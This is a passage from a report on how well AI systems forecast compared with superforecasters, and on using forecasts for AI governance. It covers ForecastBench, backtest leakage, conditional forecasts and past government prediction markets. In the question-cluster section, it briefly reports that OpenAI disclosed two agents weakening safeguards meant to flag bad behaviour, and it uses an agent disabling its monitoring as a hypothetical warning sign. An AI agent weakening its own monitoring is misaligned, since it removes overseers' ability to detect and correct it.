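De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says that Cup results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Even so, the results helped change his mind. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close.

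### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

The other main live comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with 500 questions per round. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a forecasting platform run by the think tank RAND. The institute considers the market questions the better test of human-like judgment because they cover one-off events.

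The superforecasters and today's AI systems answered different questions, so their Brier scores need adjusting for difficulty. For market questions, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts it from the forecaster's own score. A negative result means the forecaster was more accurate than the market price. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on questions where the price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The leaderboard then converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index, where higher is better.

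In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

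Many of the confidence intervals overlap, and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and said the statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has stayed fixed since July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. ForecastBench does use the median of several superforecasters, which captures some of the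 benefit of a group, but not what people learn from arguing with each other.

The human sample is also small. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave one set of forecasts, and only 57 of the market questions they answered have resolved. Some AI entries have answered about 3,000.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone could settle these from sports or climate records, so they are not much like the unprecedented situations that officials ask about. This limits what a government can learn from ForecastBench, whichever side is ahead.

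Good Judgment's most serious criticism is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price on market questions. An earlier analysis by the institute found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, close to the maximum of 1.

The company also points to a *Financial Times* backtest on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the AI relied on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the AI. The Fed did cut rates, but this one result is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment, because a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than theirs.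 The test began with the November 2024 decision and the Fed meets eight times a year, so it can have covered little more than a dozen decisions.

Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's tournaments, saying that Pros led bots by a large margin, which was true of the results then available. Metaculus reported its spring results on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and most of that lead had disappeared.

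### What copying the market price would score

The most detailed evidence on copying market prices comes from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis with public code. It calculates that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged on ForecastBench's market questions would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index as of 11 August 2026.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The market price on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0769.
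2. Entrants see a price from ten days earlier, which is less accurate. It adds 0.0076 to the average, which makes about 0.0845.
3. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), and 100 × (1 − √0.0845) is about 70.9.

A score of 70.93 therefore means the forecaster did not improve on the market price. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both improved on it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.93 or lower.

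Dominus also ran a stricter statistical test on 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for running many tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entries would appear to beat the price by luck. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both did significantly better. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters than for Cassi, which drew attention because it had scored well on much of the same data.

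The test behind the figure of 442 uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the price on the due date. Dominus describes these entries as doing worse than the price they were shown, but that price was older. An entry that copied it would score slightly worse than the due-date price and, with enough questions, might count as one of the 442. The entries also span 33 rounds, so many of them are older models.

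ForecastBench runs its own plain models with and without the market price, and they do much better with it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1, still worse than copying the price. Some outside entries also stay close to the price, and one top-30 entry was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts. This does not prove copying, since two good forecasts of the same event should be similar. Superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

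Published scores on ForecastBench can also shift when nobody has changed a forecast. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their predictions dated from 2024. Their adjusted score stayed the same, but the newer questions were harder for the market, which changed the scale for everyone. Comparing an April score for humans with an August score for an AI could therefore give the wrong answer about which was better.

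For an official who can already see a live market price, the due-date price is the right standard, because the official would see today's price and not one from ten days ago. Replacing that price with the forecast of most AI systems would make the official's estimate worse, but combining the two may help. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater on 322 heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market had a Brier score of 0.1106 and the AI 0.1258, where lower is better, but a weighted combination of the two beat the market alone.

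The system's forecast must have reflected something that traders had missed or underweighted. The gains from adding an AI forecast are probably small where the price is close to 0% or 100%, as it is on half of ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. An official could therefore start from the price, ask a good AI system why its forecast differs, and focus on questions where the price is near 50%.

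Many questions that governments ask have no market. Neither the copier line nor a leaderboard on which every entrant saw the price can show how well AI does on those questions. Plain models did very badly without the price, but a good scaffold may make a large difference. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.085 without seeing the price, against 0.096 for the price alone. However, this result came from a backtest, and backtests have their own problems.

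### Why backtests mislead

Alur and colleagues' main claim, published in November 2025, was that their system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions, it had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters and 0.1451 for the general public. In Metaculus's most recent live comparison at the time, from the second quarter of 2025, the Pros were 20 points ahead of the bots. The two results do not contradict each other, because the systems and questions were different, but a government relying on the backtest could easily have concluded that AI had caught up with the best humans several months before live tests showed it.

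Researchers had already claimed human-level forecasting in 2024, but Paleka and colleagues found flaws in the benchmarks behind such claims. One flaw is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a test in 2024 includes only questions that have already resolved, and one of them is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be final until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in an influential 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another dataset were trivial for similar reasons.

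Questions that software writes from old news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such dataset, simple classifiers with no knowledge of events got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right from patterns in the wording. Some questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

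Search engines also leak later information, even when they filter by date. Web pages change without a new publication date, and the ranking of old pages reflects what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, though it might have guessed that from earlier news.

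Alur and colleagues used a second model to check search results for leakage, then checked 502 of these results by hand. The table shows what they found.

| | The model flagged a leak | The model flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|
| There was a leak | 16 | 9 |
| There was no leak | 65 | 412 |

This checker missed 9 of the 25 real leaks (36%), though they present it as cautious because most of its mistakes were false alarms. Only about 2% of the results it passed contained a leak, but, as with Murphy's filters, a small rate adds up over many searches. They also ran their system on live markets, where leaks are impossible, and found it highly competitive with the market, though they call the sample modest.

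Even a partial leak can distort scores a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from what it would have been without the leak to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − *w* and the Brier score, which squares errors, by (1 − *w*)². Suppose a system would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

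The effect is largest for surprising, heavily covered events, because remembering the outcome helps most with those. Governments care a lot about such events, so a backtest could be especially misleading about how well a system would warn of a shock.

The usual check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff and treat a big drop as a sign of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still showed the pattern that the check would flag, because models know more about the world close to their cutoff and do worse as their knowledge goes out of date. The check can also miss leaks, because a model that has seen the answers may still have stable scores.

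Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since genuine knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. The other compares the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff means it cannot have seen the answers. Their methods detected leaks they had planted in a model. They found no significant leakage in five leading models at the cutoffs they tested, so a backtest that looks suspicious may still be valid.

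Live tests avoid the problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this point about ForecastBench. But live tests are slow, and a system may be outdated by the time enough questions have resolved to judge it.

### Is human accuracy the ceiling?

Bots may level off at about the accuracy of the best humans. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple software. They think much of the remaining error comes from irreducible randomness in the events themselves, and that trained humans are already close to the limit.

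This matches *q*(1 − *q*), the part of the expected Brier score that does not depend on the forecast, where *q* is the event's probability. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, even a forecaster who says exactly 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If good human forecasters usually say close to 70% in such cases, AI can improve on them very little.

The bot team went from 20 points behind the Pros to about level with them in a year, which fits this prediction but would also fit bots that are about to overtake humans. Progress was faster than some expected. In early July 2026, Scott Alexander extended Metaculus's trend line, added nine months of progress for scaffolding, and estimated that AI would match the top Pros in about six months. The spring results then showed that the bot team had nearly matched them on questions from the first months of the year.

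The next year or so should give a better answer. If general models keep gaining 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale and those gains carry over to the head-to-head score, the bot team should be about 10 points ahead of the Pros by late 2027, a lead large enough to show clearly in a single season's results. If the score is still around zero by then, Kapoor and Narayanan's view will look much stronger.

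There is some reason to doubt that humans are at the limit of what can be predicted. Alur and colleagues' combined forecast beat the market price, so the price did not reflect everything that was knowable. The amount of irreducible error also depends on how much research a forecaster can do. De Neufville describes how Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents to answer a question in the Metaculus Cup. Few human forecasters would do that, and an outcome that looks random to someone who reads only English-language news may be fairly predictable to someone who has seen the results.

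De Neufville now thinks human judgment, the hard-to-quantify sense of how things tend to go, is less important to forecasting than he used to believe. He argues that people often use judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, and AI can do that analysis in the time available. The bots have done best on numerical questions at Metaculus and dataset questions at ForecastBench, where analysis matters most. But Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about geopolitics, so it could still hold even if AI became much better than humans at forecasting economic data.

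Top human forecasters now use AI for research. This makes the prediction harder to test, because it concerns humans with simple tools, and a frontier model is not one. If bots do pull ahead of the Pros, they will probably be beating people who already use AI, which would be stronger evidence against a ceiling than beating people who don't.

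## Are the questions of AI governance too open-ended for forecasting tools?

AI forecasters have done well on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. An official working on AI is more likely to ask whether companies will lose control of their own systems. The objection that forecasting tools cannot help with such questions combines six claims:

- No set of rules can resolve the important questions cleanly.
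- The answers lie years ahead.
- The events have no precedent.
- Officials want to know what a policy would cause, which is different from what will happen.
- Publishing a forecast may change the outcome.
- Officials often do not know which question to ask.

Forecasters have workable answers to some of these, including the claim about resolution. The claim about cause and effect is the hardest to answer.

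### Questions with no clean answer

For an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, partly because the country does not routinely count colds, so nobody might be able to show a halving even if it happened. The 7% therefore combines the chance that colds halve with the chance that statistics would show it. A forecast for "Will governments keep AI under control?" would have the same problem to a greater degree.

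One way to forecast an open-ended question is to appoint judges to settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defines this as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree, and the middle estimate of the year, if it happens, was 2050.

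Judges can resolve almost any question, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and at first mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each. A forecaster who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most of the panel will choose something else. After readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, it corrected both that post and the full report.

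Precise rules can also exclude the event an official cares about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, but these did not count because Anthropic had already released both. The institute was right to apply its rule strictly, but an official who wanted to know whether governments would start blocking models would have learned more from the news than from the survey question.

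### One question turned into five

"Will automated AI research outrun oversight?" is too vague to score, but an official can replace it with a question cluster, a set of precise questions that each cover part of the original. A good starting point is the share of research tasks that agents complete without human help, which OpenAI publishes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), citing the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

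A cluster written in December 2026 might look like this:

| Question | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI report that agents completed at least 80% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2027? | Automation inside one leading company | Other companies, and work that researchers do not hand over |
| Will METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, report before 2028 that a model completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time? | Ability as outsiders measure it | Performance on messier real work |
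| Will safety and alignment make up a larger share of OpenAI's research effort in September 2027 than a year earlier? | Whether effort on safety is keeping up | Whether that effort works |
| Will OpenAI disclose before 2028 that an agent weakened its safety monitoring and nobody noticed for a week? | Failures of oversight | Failures that stay hidden |
| Will a US, UK or EU law in force on 1 January 2028 require leading developers to report how much of their research AI does? | Whether governments can see what is happening | Whether they understand it or act on it |

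A straight line through OpenAI's two figures reaches 85% in October 2027. A line through their log-odds, which keeps the forecast below 100%, reaches 84%. The 80% threshold is therefore slightly below the trend, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If researchers assign harder tasks, the success rate could fall even as the agents improve.

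How OpenAI counts successes also matters. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and that the published success rates exclude uncertain outcomes. If the October figure also excludes them, and they make up a fifth of all tasks, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI has also given no date for its next update. The rules could void the question if no comparable figure appears, but the forecast would then ignore the possibility that OpenAI stops publishing, which an overseer would want to know. A company also has a reason to manage a figure that it knows regulators are watching.

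METR's measure is more independent of the company, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Results on test tasks may be a poor guide to real work. Naam (2026) compares, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with an estimate extrapolated from benchmark scores, which is 33 times as long. An official who uses both measures can at least see how far apart they are.

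Some data is available on the question about safety effort. OpenAI's tally of safety and alignment work, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracks. OpenAI calls this tally a proxy for where researchers direct their effort.

The answer to the monitoring question is hard to interpret. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. Another disclosure could mean that oversight is failing, or that it works well enough to catch failures and the company is honest about them. The absence of another disclosure would be just as ambiguous.

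"Outrun" is a comparison, so the official also has to know how likely the answers are to occur together. Suppose there is a 60% chance that OpenAI reaches the 80% threshold and a 60% chance that no reporting law is in force. The chance of both is 36% if the two are independent, but it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Adding a question about the combination would give an estimate of that chance, and it comes closer to the original worry than any of the five questions alone.

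The cluster still leaves out developers that publish nothing, including any government's secret projects. It also cannot show how much oversight would be enough. Reassuring answers to all five questions would give an official good reason to worry less about OpenAI, but little reassurance about other developers.

### Years ahead

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 today. On the question about colds, Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%, both close to FutureSearch's 7%, but all three could be wrong. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that ForecastBench's longer-range questions, which depend more on judgment, have not yet resolved.

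Forecasts of AI progress have already had an early test, because some made for 2030 have failed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

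The table adds results from LEAP, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median LEAP expert, late 2025: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
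| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | LEAP group medians, spring 2026: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

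Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's estimates fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects a rise of two points each time will soon guess far too low.

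Todd's review came before the forecasts' deadline at the end of 2026, which makes underestimates easier to find. A model can beat a forecast at any time, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. The misses are also related, since a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace of progress will miss on several benchmarks at once, so the long list of misses contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Neither point explains an error as large as the one on FrontierMath.

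Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Naam's comparison leads to the opposite conclusion from Todd's about the scale of AI's effect on real work. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is among the most accurate forecasts in Todd's review, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it predicted. Yet Naam finds that the tasks AI could complete at 80% success in that scenario are 111 times as long as those at OpenAI. Whether forecasters were too cautious depends on whether they were predicting benchmarks, revenue or work inside a company.

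Judging forecasters by their record on short questions may favour the wrong ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years on average to happen, and until then people who had always said roughly 0% would have better scores than people who had correctly said 2%. The choice of forecasters also affects the answer. The same essay reports that Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group, was relatively bullish on transformative change from AI, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a survey on existential risk were more bearish.

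Superforecasters do not always expect slower AI progress than experts do, though. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. An official could reasonably give AI experts more weight on AI capabilities. The official should also be suspicious of a 2030 forecast if AI has already reached the forecast's 2026 milestone.

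### Events without precedent

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander also asked the systems from FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty that slows AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander says his movement has recently put its money and energy into securing such a treaty. He had an "uh oh" moment at the numbers, but decided that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at.

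There is a good case for setting the forecasts aside. Developers mostly test these systems on elections, wars and other events due within a year or so. A treaty to slow down a technology, enforced by methods still under development, is very different from those events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI experts have beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. It also reports another miss from the summer of 2026, when forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

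But the treaty depends mainly on politics, and AI experts' better record is mostly on technical questions. Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. The essay's technical forecasts, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves, held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. If this is typical, people close to AI have little reason to trust their own judgment over a forecaster's on whether the US and China will sign the treaty.

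The question also requires several things to happen together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the two countries agree on some binding limit on AI, a 25% chance that such an agreement slows development, and a 25% chance that an agreement that slows development uses cryptographic verification. The chance of all three is then about 1.9%. Someone who thinks the treaty is much more likely has to say which of these numbers is too low. A weaker agreement would be much more likely, and a government might care about it nearly as much.

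A low figure therefore seems reasonable, but nobody knows whether these systems can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance on questions like this. Checking would take about a hundred comparable questions, of which about one would come true at 1% and five at 5%, and there are not a hundred comparable treaties. Alexander's essay also gives no deadline for the forecast, and 1% by 2028 would mean something very different from 1% by 2050.

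### Why "if the law passes" does not measure the law's effect

Officials often want to compare options, so they might ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a serious AI accident within two years if a licensing law passes. Even if this forecast and the one for the case in which the law fails are both perfect, comparing them can make the law appear to raise the risk when it actually lowers it, or the reverse.

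Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems prove alarming, with near misses in the news, and a 70% chance that things stay calm. The law passes in 80% of the alarming cases and 10% of the calm ones, and it cuts the risk of an accident by a fifth in either case.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
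| Alarming | 30% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The law passes in 31% of all cases (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), and about 77% of those are alarming. A perfect forecaster would therefore give these answers:

- If the law passes, the chance of an accident is 0.77 × 40% + 0.23 × 8%, or about 33%.
- If it does not pass, the chance is about 13%, because most of those cases are calm.

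The law lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points, although it appears to more than double the risk. The risk would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 8% = 17.6% if the law passed in every case, and 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22% if it passed in none.

Alexander gives a similar example about elections. An AI might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, a 90% chance of winning the presidency if nominated and Gavin Newsom a 50% chance. It might do so because the party would nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis that had already turned voters against the Republicans. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given situation.

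LEAP's conditional forecasts need the same care. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference may not be due to faster AI alone, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as how much of life has moved online. The institute says only that its scenarios partially identify the additional risk.

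The remedy is to make forecasts for the alarming and calm cases separately, then weight them by how likely each case is. In the example, this recovers the 4.4 points exactly. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but an AI could forecast them all at a higher cost. The method works only if the variables include everything that affects both the law's chances of passing and the accident rate, and exclude the law's own consequences. For example, if the forecaster holds the number of training runs fixed, the calculation omits any benefit the law has from reducing them.

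There is little evidence on how well AI answers conditional questions. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. FutureSearch has added a feature for causal forecasts, and at least one company combines many conditional forecasts, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well that works.

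Testing a causal forecast is difficult because nobody sees what would have happened without the law. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This could show whether a system can distinguish a conditional question from a causal one, but it will not show whether the system can predict how AI companies respond to licensing laws.

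### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments use forecasts to avoid bad outcomes, and a forecast that helps them do so will look wrong afterwards. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 40% if officials do nothing and 10% if they act, and they act only when the forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% leads officials to act, which lowers the chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no published number can be accurate.

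If officials respond gradually, there may be a forecast that remains accurate after they act on it. Suppose the risk of an accident is 40% without added precautions, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the risk by half a point. A forecast of *p* then produces a risk of 40% − *p*/2, which equals the forecast when *p* is about 27%. To find that number, the forecaster has to predict the government's reaction as well as the accident.

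A simpler answer is to publish both numbers, 40% without action and 10% with it, which remain valid whatever officials decide. Both have to be causal estimates, for the reasons above. Scoring is still a problem, since only one of the two situations will happen. A forecaster who warned of a 40% risk and prompted officials to prevent the accident would have a Brier score of 0.16, while one who complacently said 5% would score 0.0025. Lower scores are better, so a government that ranks its forecasters on raw scores would reward the complacent one.

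Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If supporters of a US-China treaty gave up because an AI put its chances at 1%, those chances would fall further. Supporters need to know how much their effort would raise the probability, which the 1% forecast does not measure.

### Knowing what to ask

An official may not know in advance which events would matter. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench does not measure the work of formulating the right questions before forecasting. LEAP's question about restrictions on initial release shows how easily a reasonable question can miss the events that matter.

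Conditional trees are one way to search for better questions. The forecaster starts with a distant outcome, lists earlier events that might change its probability, and forecasts the outcome with and without each event. The most informative event becomes the first branching point, and the process repeats along each branch.

Suppose the chance of a major AI accident by 2035 is 20%, and the official is choosing between two early indicators. The first is OpenAI reaching the 80% threshold, which has a 50% chance of happening. The estimate would rise to 22% if it happened and fall to 18% if it did not. The second is a disclosure that an agent disabled its monitoring for weeks, which has only a 10% chance of happening. The estimate would rise to 47% if it happened and fall to 17% if it did not. The expected improvement in the Brier score is *r*(1 − *r*)*d*², where *r* is the indicator's chance of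 happening and *d* is the gap between the two estimates. This gives 0.0004 for the threshold and 0.0081 for the disclosure, so the disclosure is about 20 times more informative even though it is unlikely to happen.

The official is looking for warning signs, which do not have to cause the accident, so a tree does not need causal estimates. It does need conditional forecasts, though, and AI systems have done worse on those.

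Another approach is to let forecasters answer in their own words. A question such as "How will the US government first stop the public from using a leading AI model?" would have allowed for an export-control order, which the LEAP question did not. Chandak and colleagues score such answers by giving 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the forecaster's stated probability of being right. A forecaster who gives an answer a 20% probability earns 0.36 if it is right and loses 0.04 if it is wrong. A forecaster who honestly states a probability *r* expects to earn *r*², and so does best by giving the answer they think is most likely. Someone still has to decide whether two differently worded answers are the same, which is hard when the answer is a policy rather than, say, the name of a prime minister.

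Models can also write the questions, but the ones they write from news articles have the biases that Paleka and colleagues describe. One partial fix is to add slightly altered versions of each question that resolve the other way, so that a forecaster cannot do well just by guessing that the event happened. This improves the test but does not make the questions more useful to an official, and questions drawn from the news will still leave out risks that reporters have not noticed.

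More modestly, an official can use a model to sharpen a question they already have. Alexander suggests telling an ordinary chatbot to rewrite any vague question as a proper forecasting question and check the new version with the user before answering. An official who asked whether AI research would outrun oversight could then reject a version that only counted tasks at OpenAI, or ask for one about fast automation without a reporting law.

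## What happened when governments tried prediction markets and scored forecasts?

The US and British governments have tried crowd forecasting several times since 2001. As far as is publicly known, none of the programmes they set up for their own analysts is still running in December 2026. The Pentagon cancelled the first before it produced any forecasts, and the later ones closed even though they worked reasonably well.

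### The Policy Analysis Market

In May 2001, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited companies to show that markets could forecast events that mattered to the military. One of the two winners was Net Exchange, which specialised in markets for complex packages of goods. It worked with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has published a short history of the project. The company's president named the project the Policy Analysis Market.

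The plan covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability, economic growth, and US military and financial involvement for each quarter. They would also forecast a few broader figures, such as world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. That made about a hundred basic markets. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, would judge afterwards how much instability each country had seen. The team chose a single region because the company charged a lot for these judgments.

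The organisers also planned to add contracts on specific events, such as US recognition of Palestine in the first quarter of 2005, as situations arose (Looney, 2004, *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*).

The most ambitious feature was that traders could bet on combinations of events. Looney reproduces an example from the project's website that combines whether Jordan's monarchy would fall with whether the Iraqi regime would survive a month of war. Each contract pays $1 if its combination occurs.

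| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The prices imply a 35% chance that Jordan's monarchy will fall. That chance is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, if the Iraqi regime survives and 0.05/0.50, or 10%, if it does not. An intelligence agency could therefore see which events traders thought were connected. Hanson's team also wanted traders to forecast how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. Prices like these would not have shown that effect, because the US might withdraw its troops when the country was already becoming unstable.

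Combinations also spread a small number of traders over a large number of prices. In an early trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure. To fix this, the team used an automated market maker, software that always quotes a price for every combination, so traders do not have to wait for someone to take the other side. In laboratory tests, six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no questions. The market maker was more accurate than the other methods the team tried.

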